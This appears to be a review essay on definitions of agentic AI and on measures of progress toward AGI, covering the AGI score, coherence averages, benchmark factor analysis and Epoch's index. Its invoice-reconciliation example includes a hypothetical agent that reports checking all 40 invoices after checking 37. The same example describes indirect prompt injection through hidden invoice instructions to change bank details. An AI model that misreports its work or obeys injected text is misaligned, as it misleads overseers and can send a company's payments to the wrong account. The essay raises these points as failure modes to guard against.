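Recent reviews largely agree on what an agentic system does, but not on what the term "agentic AI" covers. *Beyond Pipelines* names three capabilities that researchers and companies treat as central: planning (breaking a goal into steps), tool use, and memory (keeping track of information over a long task). Most definitions also include pursuing a goal with little human supervision. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) defines agentic AI as AI that "can autonomously pursue goals in dynamic environments requiring adaptation, interaction and reasoning". Generative AI, by contrast, produces content from a user's specific instructions.

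Memory is the least certain item on this list, since *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) lists limited long-term memory among the main weaknesses of agentic AI. Both descriptions can be right. An agent can save notes in a file or database, and its harness can later put the relevant ones back into the model's input. But the model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, and Schneider describes updating them continuously as an open problem. An agent can therefore look up a supplier's payment terms in its notes every time it needs them without the model ever learning them.

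The reviews also disagree about who sets an agent's goals. According to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, agentic systems "adaptively reconfigure their own goals". Akinrele and colleagues hold that agents still depend on instructions from outside. Much of this disagreement may arise because "goal" can mean either the overall task or a step towards it. An agent asked to book a trip can decide to look for trains when the flights are full, but someone else decided on the trip. Haque and colleagues go further and call agentic AI's long-term objectives "entirely independent of human prompting", although the architecture they describe starts with requests from users.

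### A kind of system, a degree or a group

Schneider illustrates agentic AI with an agent sold by Anthropic that reads a computer screen and controls the mouse and keyboard to fill in forms or test software. In *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) use the same product to illustrate an "AI agent", which they distinguish from agentic AI because an AI agent works alone. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025), on manufacturing, and *Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (Gridach, Nanavati and colleagues, 2025), on research, widen the range of definitions.

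| Review | What "agentic AI" refers to | Can a single agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider | A kind of system that reasons, uses tools and pursues goals | Yes |
| Gridach and colleagues | Autonomous systems of one or more agents | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | The upper part of a scale | Yes, if it is far enough up the scale |
| Sapkota and colleagues | A group of specialised agents with a common goal | No |
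| Haque and colleagues | A network of agents under a central coordinator | No |

Sapkota and colleagues have a practical reason for reserving the term for groups. A developer who ignores the difference may build an elaborate team for a simple job, or give one agent a job that needs several. Groups can also fail in ways that a single agent can't, such as when agents pursue conflicting goals. But computer scientists already called such groups "multi-agent systems", and *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) asks whether the new vocabulary amounts to "reinventing the wheel". Haque and colleagues reply that the older systems followed hand-written rules and strict communication protocols, while agentic AI can adapt to problems that nobody programmed it for. That difference is real, but it concerns how each agent works, so it would apply equally to an agent working alone.

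Ren and colleagues borrow the idea of "agenticness" from OpenAI. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and environment are, the better it adapts to the unexpected, and the more it can do without human intervention. An agent becomes agentic AI at a "sufficiently high threshold", but they give no figure for it. They also draw agentic AI as a separate stage in the history of agents, which fits poorly with a gradual scale.

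Even so, a scale describes these systems better than the other two definitions do. Ten agents that pass invoices along a fixed sequence have less freedom than one agent that chooses its own next step, so counting agents is a poor way to identify autonomy. Schneider's definition describes a kind of system, but it also comes with a scale from no autonomy (level 0) to full autonomy (level 4). Agentic AI ranges from level 2, where a person oversees a task of several steps, to level 4, where the system makes decisions independently, so the label applies to systems that need very different amounts of supervision.

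*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades agents by how they use tools, which is easier to observe. The simplest agents always call the same tool for a given kind of input. More advanced ones run several tools in a fixed order, and others choose tools as a case develops, for example by switching from a genetic database to a metabolic analysis when the likely diagnosis changes. Agents that check their own work rank above these.

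### One task through the loop

In Sapkota and colleagues' version of the agent's loop, the agent starts from a goal and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. Haque and colleagues add a reflection stage after the agent observes each result. Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its 40 supplier invoices for September, which means checking each one against the company's purchase order.

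| Stage | What the agent does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the goal | Reads the instruction to match the invoices, report differences and pay nothing | "September" could mean the invoice date or the delivery date |
| Plan | Lists the steps: collect documents, compare amounts, investigate differences, write a report | The plan leaves out refunds |
| Act with a tool | Asks the accounting system for the order behind a €1,200 invoice | It requests the order of another supplier with a similar name |
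| Observe | Reads that the order was for €1,000 | It misreads the amount |
| Revise | Searches for the missing €200 and finds an email agreeing to a delivery charge | It assumes there was a delivery charge without finding a record |
| Stop | Writes its report after the last invoice | It stops after 37 invoices and reports that it has checked all 40 |

The agent repeats the middle stages for every invoice, so it has many chances to make each mistake. Other people can also cause errors. An invoice could contain hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent might follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists stronger protection against it among the improvements agents need before they can match human reliability.

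A group of agents would divide the work. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) describes a design in which an "orchestrator" splits the goal into smaller tasks, and a "delegate" passes these to specialised agents and combines their results. One agent might read the invoices while another searches the orders. Agents can then check each other's work, but errors can also spread between them. If the agent reading the invoices records dollars as euros, the others will use the wrong amounts even if they make no mistakes themselves.

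### How errors compound

Schneider warns that errors can accumulate over the longer tasks that agents take on, even though reasoning makes errors less common. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter:

P = pⁿ

- P is the probability that the whole task succeeds.
- p is the probability that the agent gets any one step right.
- n is the number of steps.

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and about a 90% chance of completing 10. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step, making a tenth as many mistakes.

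The calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the task and that the steps are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't affect the chance of success at another. Neither assumption holds if the agent can detect and repair its mistakes. Suppose it retrieves the wrong supplier's order at step 40, notices at step 41 that the names do not match, and retrieves the right one. The mistake changed what the agent did next, and the task can still succeed. If the agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes in this way and the rest occur independently, the rate of unrepaired mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

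Even if an agent never corrects its mistakes, its errors may not be independent. An agent might misunderstand the task in one run out of 100 and get every step of that run wrong, but make no mistakes in the other 99. It would average 99% reliability per step and still complete the task 99% of the time. Per-step reliability therefore cannot predict success on a long task unless one also knows how the errors are related. Timed tests avoid this problem by measuring success on whole tasks.

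An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Schneider reports that researchers have questioned whether language models can usefully reflect on their own answers without outside information, and that some of the apparent gains from reflection came from outside feedback, such as error messages from software that checks code. In a chip design example from Ghosh and Mittal, the outside feedback comes from a simulator. An agent writes the code for a circuit, runs it in the simulator, finds a timing fault in the results, changes the code and tries again.

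The company's accounts provide a similar check on invoices, since the matched invoices should add up to the recorded total. This check would miss two errors that cancel out, and finding an error after the agent has sent a payment may be too late. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* treats checking and recovery as basic requirements of an agent's design, and calls the transition from chatbot to reliable agent incomplete.

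### From agentic AI to AGI

Autonomy is how much a system can do without a person's help, while generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. A system can have either without the other. Deep Blue chose its own moves throughout a game but could only play chess. Gridach and colleagues describe a more recent case, Coscientist, an agent that uses GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. It designed and optimised a reaction that joins molecules using a palladium catalyst. Coscientist has considerable autonomy within one science, although GPT-4 can discuss many other subjects. An ordinary chatbot can do a wide range of tasks, such as explaining a poem, drafting a contract and suggesting a recipe, but it has little autonomy because it does nothing further until the user writes again.

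Autonomy and generality can support each other. A chatbot can only explain how to reconcile invoices, but the same model with access to the accounts may be able to reconcile them. Some definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, also require autonomy. But an agent that can work alone for longer on the same kind of task has become more autonomous without becoming more general. Evidence for a path from agentic AI to AGI would have to show that agents succeed at a wider range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

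Much of the evidence in the reviews is about interest in agents. Sapkota and colleagues present a chart of rising Google searches for "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as a sign of growing awareness of a technological leap. Ren and colleagues cite the research firm Gartner, which named agentic AI the top strategic technology trend for 2025. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports a market worth $5.1 billion in 2024 and a forecast that nearly a third of business software will include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. It also describes a sequence from narrow AI to AGI and then superintelligence, and acknowledges that AGI does not yet exist. Searches and sales can grow because a product is useful or because people expect it to be, but they don't measure how general the product is.

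Other reviews rely on stages and diagrams. Akinrele and colleagues add a stage called "Cognitive AI" after agentic AI, with AGI as the ultimate aim. Systems at that stage would keep lasting memories, revise their beliefs and monitor their own reasoning. The supporting table and drawings show what they think is missing, but not that adding it would produce AGI. The experiments they cite mostly document weaknesses. On the Belief-R benchmark, for example, many models failed to revise their conclusions reliably when given new information. Akinrele and colleagues also warn against confusing strong benchmark performance with cognition.

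Haque and colleagues make a bolder claim, that "only Agentic AI" offers an expedient way to reach the field's old goal of human-like cognition and autonomous problem-solving. They support this by describing what earlier systems lacked, but that does not rule out other approaches. A diagram of an agent's parts also does not show how well the parts work together. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an observation that most agentic systems still run in simulations or on past data within a single institution.

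*Agentic Software* (2026) proposes four stages of software development, from current coding assistants to self-evolving systems, and gives "AGI assistants" as a prospective example of the last stage. It reports that agents score above 80% on isolated programming tasks but below 38% when they must keep developing software over time. The paper attributes the gap to weaknesses in memory, checking and context handling, and predicts that fully autonomous development will need several more years of research. These figures measure how far agents are from autonomous programming, not their ability in other fields.

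Schneider comes closest to testing generality, using scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Early generative models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o scored below 10%. In a later comparison, raising the reasoning effort from "none" to "high" improved performance by more than 35%. Schneider concludes that agentic AI may be a major step towards AGI, but adds that more computation may not be enough and that a shortage of training data could stall progress.

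The ARC comparison is evidence that reasoning helps with unfamiliar puzzles. It is weaker evidence about agents because it varied how much the model reasoned, not whether it could use tools or work unsupervised. Schneider also reports that the benefit of reasoning is uneven. Reasoning models did only slightly better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many disciplines, although scores already had little room to improve. Translation also improved only slightly, and models that reason at length did not necessarily show more social intelligence.

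## Human ability tests given to AI models

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors compared AI systems with people by giving the systems the kinds of mental test that people take. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, covers ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and combines the results into an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

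The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people with large vocabularies usually also know a lot of facts, but they are less reliably good at rotating shapes in their heads. An analyst would therefore infer that vocabulary and factual knowledge depend on one ability and rotating shapes depends on another.

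Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results of many such analyses in three layers. The bottom layer has over 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze for a path or remembering which name goes with which face. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The top layer is the general factor (g), which links the broad abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) places the AGI score in a separate dispute over whether AI models have a general factor of their own.

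Almost all the major intelligence tests now follow the theory, although some psychologists have published critiques of it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The list includes the physical abilities that the AGI score omits, and it treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AGI score treats them as two.

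### How the AGI score works

Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points. A domain consists of narrower abilities, and a system earns points by reaching a fixed standard on each. The standards take many forms:

- Science (2 points): top marks in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, the university-level exams that American secondary schools offer.
- Induction (4 points): Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and supplies the missing one. Half the points are for matrices described in words and half for matrices shown as pictures. In each form, a system earns one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile.
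- Adaptation (1 point): the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker infers a sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and has to find a new rule when the old one changes without warning. A system may make at most 14 errors.
- Avoiding invented facts (4 points): a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web.
- Long-term memory storage (10 points): recalling a story, a phone number, a set of faces or a procedure in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experience.

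The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, a standard few graduates would meet. The top Advanced Placement mark often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of candidates, and full marks for induction require the 90th percentile. The fluency tests require only the level of a typical well-educated adult. Three points are for generating images and short videos, which people normally need tools to do. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges this difference but includes the tasks as a measure of the capacity to turn abstract ideas into new visual information.

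The score is based on tasks that Hendrycks's team specified, sometimes with a dataset as a partial check, rather than on an automatic benchmark. Anyone can test a system by hand. This lets evaluators use better tests as they appear, but two evaluators can reach different totals for the same system.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

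| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video, links between the senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
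| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5, 18 came from knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 2 came from working memory. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. GPT-5 had only 4 points left to gain in those first four domains, so a later model could raise the total much further only by improving in the others.

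This profile is jagged, but the scoring hides some of the unevenness. Each domain is capped at 10 points, so the profile shows where a system falls short of the human standard but not how far it exceeds it. For example, a system that proves new theorems gets the same 10 for mathematics as one that can do competition problems and undergraduate calculus.

Developers have since replaced both models. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the 2025 results. With no published score for a 2026 model, the profiles are best read as a record of older models. The zero for memory storage describes GPT-5 as it was in 2025 and is not a measurement of current systems.

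### How the total depends on the weights

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the score to suggest that AI was already halfway to AGI, and expected the rest to require mostly "business-as-usual research and engineering". In a later note on the essay, Khoja, who was one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

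Reading 57% as a distance travelled assumes that the weights are right. The score is a weighted average:

Score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

- s is the percentage of the available points that the system earned in a domain.
- w is the weight of that domain. The ten weights add up to 1.

GPT-5's domain scores, in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. With equal weights, its total is 57%. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning carry 20% each, and the other six domains share the remaining 20%, the total rises to 79%. The first four contribute 0.2 × 360 = 72 points and the other six contribute (0.2 ÷ 6) × 210 = 7. If the same four domains share 20% and the other six share 80%, the total is 46%. A firm that wants reports written could defend the weights that give 79%, while a firm that wants an assistant to learn its procedures might prefer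 those that give 46%.

Weights matter less when psychologists test people, because someone who is strong in one domain tends to be strong in the rest. Hendrycks's team weighted the domains equally because this correlation may not hold for AI systems, which left no basis for treating any domain as more important. That is a fair reason for not favouring reasoning or knowledge, but the same lack of correlation is why the choice of weights affects the total so much.

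A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% however the domains are weighted, so the threshold in the definition does not depend on the weights. Lower scores do, which makes the definition more robust than the percentage. The team also warns that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by having no long-term memory storage. A score of 95% rules out a complete lack of long-term memory storage, but half of one domain could still be missing.

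A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more heavily. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten domain scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 scores zero in one domain, so its geometric mean is zero regardless of its other scores. This result depends on how the abilities are divided. If storage and retrieval formed one domain, as in McGrew's list, GPT-5 would score 20% on it. With nine equally weighted domains, its arithmetic mean would be 61% and its geometric mean would be 54% instead of zero.

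### A measure that penalises uneven profiles

An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, much as a complex machine can do no more than its weakest part allows. His measure uses a family of averages that allow progressively less compensation:

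Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

- Mₚ is the system's average at a given setting of p.
- s is again the system's percentage score in one domain.
- p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. A value of 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean (as a limit, since the formula itself would divide by zero), and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still.

For a system with two domains, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Two scores of 50 give 50 on all three. The coherence score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, so it falls as the scores become more uneven.

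| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5's ordinary average instead of 57%, which makes little difference. The 16% at p = 0 matters more, because the true geometric mean is zero. He replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which he calls a minimum detectable level of competence. The published 16% corresponds to one millionth of full marks, far less than the tests could detect, since the smallest award in the AGI score is a tenth of a domain's marks. This constant, which nobody measured, accounts for a large part of GPT-5's low score. Using 1% of full marks instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence score from 24% to roughly 36%.

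The coherence score is also very sensitive to a single domain. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. His formula gives it a coherence score of about 55%, more than twice GPT-5's, while its ordinary average rises by only three points. Such a large increase is reasonable if the missing memory holds everything else back, but the formula assumes that it does. A person deaf from birth might score zero on auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero too.

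Fourati offers some support from other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These two near matches are weak evidence that the measures track the same thing, because percentages from different tests have no common scale and developers could raise the puzzle scores without making a system's abilities more even.

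He also applies his formula to published results for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models on 17 benchmarks, and finds that models with similar average scores can differ sharply in coherence. This updates the method but not the human ability profile, because most of the benchmarks test skills such as coding, mathematics and science.

The most useful part of the proposal is reporting several averages together. A large gap between them means a system's abilities are uneven, and the domain scores show where it is weak.

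### Google DeepMind's framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, researchers at Google DeepMind argue that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, including metacognition and social cognition, which Hendrycks's team did not treat as separate domains. To compare systems with people, they propose testing a large sample of adults on the same tasks.

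Each task should target a particular ability, and the set should vary in difficulty and format. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, every estimate should include a measure of its uncertainty.

The framework doesn't combine the ten faculties into one number, so it doesn't have to weigh memory against reasoning, for example. Evaluators still have to combine several tasks within each faculty. According to the paper, a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together, because most people are above the median in at least one. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand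 would be below the median on all ten. The faculties are correlated in people, so the real share is larger, but still less than half. The 99th percentile is a much better guide, because at most 10% of the sample could beat a system at that level on even one faculty.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a measurement but reports no results for real systems, and the three profiles it shows are hypothetical. When Google announced the paper in March 2026, it also launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to build the missing tests.

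### Whether the tests measure the same abilities in machines

Human ability tests raise the same problem as bar exams. A machine that does well on Raven's matrices may lack the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

Some test items make different demands on a language model than on a person. Counting the letter "r" in "raspberry" is easy for a literate adult, who can see the letters. A language model receives text in chunks that may contain several letters, so the question partly tests how well it can recover the spelling. GPT-4 scored zero on letters, which *A Definition of AGI* attributes to this kind of difficulty. Repeating a short list of words is easier for a model than for a person because the list is still in the model's input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 handles long documents better.

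Hendrycks's team anticipates much of this objection. They use Raven's matrices to measure only abstract induction, not overall intelligence. They test many narrow abilities directly, because a system might complete a broad task by using one strength to make up for a weakness. They also treat most datasets as necessary but not sufficient evidence, and recommend rephrasing questions to detect whether a system has just learned the test. They start from human abilities because they consider people the only existing example of general intelligence.

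This defence works best when the task is itself the ability of interest. A system that can transcribe speech has a useful ability, whether or not it works the way people do, and one that forgets a user's instructions by the next day has a real weakness. The defence works less well for card sorting, which matters mainly as a sign of flexibility in other situations. It also reduces the total score to a count of tasks passed, because each result is then evidence only about the task tested. That count supports a conclusion about general ability only as far as the tested tasks represent everything else an educated adult can do.

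Aguilera Briones considers it a strength that the score's domains come from a theory the score's proponents cannot revise, but notes that they still choose how to adapt the tests, set the conditions for memory and combine the results. The proponents may have more control over the domains than this suggests, because McGrew, a member of the team, helped develop the theory, and the team chose which of its broad abilities to include.

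Researchers could settle much of this by checking, across many AI systems, whether different tests of one ability rank the systems similarly and whether those rankings predict performance on other tasks. If three tests of working memory ranked the systems in three different orders, a single score for working memory would make little sense. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they still need to establish how their ten faculties relate to real-world performance.

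### Whether external memory should count

The AGI score's storage tests require a new session and forbid external tools such as web search. *A Definition of AGI* calls some common substitutes for memory "capability contortions", such as putting everything a model might need into a very long input, or having it search a database and read the results. The team argues that long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. They also argue that looking up facts is no substitute for learning from experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

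*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* judges memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. Built-in tools count as part of the system, so a product that saves notes on every conversation and retrieves the right ones a week later could count as having memory. The framework still limits the use of some tools, because a test that lets a system answer a history question by searching the internet measures its ability to search.

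If saved notes earned GPT-5 full marks for storage, its AGI score would rise from 57% to 67% and its geometric mean from zero to 61%. Notes can easily preserve a phone number, but they might not earn full marks, because a system also has to recognise without a reminder when an old instruction applies, and some of the tests require it to match a voice or a face to a name.

External memory should count when the claim is about what a whole system can do, provided that the evaluator names the tools and gives human participants the same ones. It should not count when the claim is that the model itself has learned something. Objections about cost and scale do not justify banning external memory in either case, because they are predictions about performance. If saved notes fail on work that lasts weeks, a weeks-long test that allows notes will show it, but a test that covers only 48 hours' worth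 of experience may be too short.

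## Many benchmarks combined into one score

The AGI score combines ten domains with weights that people chose. Researchers can also let the results determine the combination, by looking at which scores rise and fall together across many models. The usual method is factor analysis, on which Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is also based. Suppose four invented models take three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | General knowledge |
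|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Models that do well on one of these tests mostly do well on the others. The correlation between scores, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one, is 0.91 for mathematics and coding, 0.80 for mathematics and knowledge, and 0.73 for coding and knowledge.

The analyst then looks for the one number per model that best reproduces the whole table. In this example, it accounts for 88% of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ from model to model. Part of the remaining 12% comes from C scoring higher than B in mathematics and coding but lower in knowledge. If the three tests were unrelated, the best single number would account for only about a third of the variance. A number that accounts for most of the variance, as this one does, corresponds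 to the general factor in human tests.

### The general factor in AI models

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of his table is empty, because the early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on the older ones. His main analysis therefore covers the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). One factor accounts for 90% of the variance in these scores, compared with the 40–60% typical of human tests.

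Release dates account for some of that 90%. Suppose the four invented models came out a year apart, in order. A straight line through the coding scores predicts 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, and a line through the knowledge scores predicts 53%, 61%, 69% and 77%. B is above both lines, but C is above the coding line and below the knowledge line. Once the analyst subtracts the lines, the correlation between coding and knowledge falls from 0.73 to zero, so the two scores were correlated only because both rose with time.

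When Krakauer removed the time trend from the real scores, the share of variance explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Most of the general factor therefore remains, and models that beat the trend for their date on one benchmark tend to beat it on the others.

The "rise and fall" in the title refers to the share of variance this factor explains, since the scores kept rising. Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks (all except GPQA Diamond) and, where he had the data, all five.

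| Period | Models | Share on one factor, four benchmarks | Share on one factor, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 or 8 | 92% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | – |

He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from making similar models larger to training some for code and others for long reasoning. This is plausible, but the initial rise depends on only three models and the last drop on only four, and Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor. Saturation could also have caused some of the fall. When most new models score above 90% on a benchmark, much of the remaining difference between them is noise, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks even if the underlying abilities are still related.

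Krakauer also finds that most correlations turn negative after he removes the general factor, with a mean of −0.24, and concludes that models trade coding ability for knowledge. But the arithmetic alone nearly guarantees a negative mean. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average, and a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five benchmarks of equal variance, the mean correlation would be −0.25 whether or not any abilities trade off.

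Larger samples also contain a general factor, though a somewhat weaker one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, found one that accounts for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which covered only 29 models, found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These percentages are not directly comparable, because including very weak models tends to raise the share and including an unusual test tends to lower it.

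### Why correlated scores do not prove a general ability

Psychologists have argued for a century about what a general factor is. Some treat it as a cause of test scores, such as the efficiency of the brain. Others follow Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If each test draws on many small skills, and different tests share some of them, their scores will correlate.

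The test scores of AI models also have common causes that are absent in a psychologist's sample of people. The numbers of hospitals and telephones correlate across countries because rich countries have more of both. Similarly, a large training run can raise a model's scores on many tests. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (adjustable weights) scored higher on the general factor, although the gains diminished with size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor in the 29-model study had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

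Training data also cause scores on different benchmarks to rise together. Developers use overlapping collections of internet text, and they know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch. A model trained on more textbooks, code and practice questions will improve on all the corresponding tests, even if it learns each subject separately. Ilić and Gignac therefore prefer to call what the scores show "achievement" rather than intelligence, as with a pupil who has covered more of the syllabus.

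None of this rules out a real general ability, which would also make scores correlate. A better test would be to train a model further on one subject, such as mathematics, and see whether it improves at unrelated tasks. Comparing finished models can't show whether their scores correlate because of such transfer or because developers trained them on all the tested subjects.

A strong general factor also does not show how capable the models are. If every score in the invented table were 20 points lower, the correlations would be the same. Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models lack, because a test on which every model scores zero has no variance. Long-term memory storage, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in the AGI score, would disappear from such an analysis. The general factor is therefore evidence that models' strengths on the tested tasks go together, which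 is only part of the claim of breadth.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a related idea to measure growth. According to Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. It allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An average of percentages cannot do this, because 60% on research mathematics is a very different achievement from 60% on school arithmetic.

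The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the capability of the model, a single number.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is low if a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.
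- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a medium one, while a new model scores 80% on the medium one and 30% on a hard one. The formula can compare the two models because both took the medium benchmark. If all the slopes are 1, it puts the new model 2.8 units above the old one. It also predicts each model's score on the benchmark it didn't take, which is 99% for the new model on the easy benchmark and 3% for the old model on the hard one.

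Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that made the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. The formula contains no dates, so the upward trend in capability comes from the scores and not from an assumption that newer models are better.

The paper assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not strictly true, but they chose it for simplicity and then checked how well it worked. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. But the errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.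 Such differences can't be seen in a single number. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for particular fields, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

### The trend since GPT-4

Epoch fixes two points on its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates all the other scores when it adds data, so a model's score can change slightly between editions.

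| Model | Release | December 2025 data | September 2026 data (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 (fixed) |
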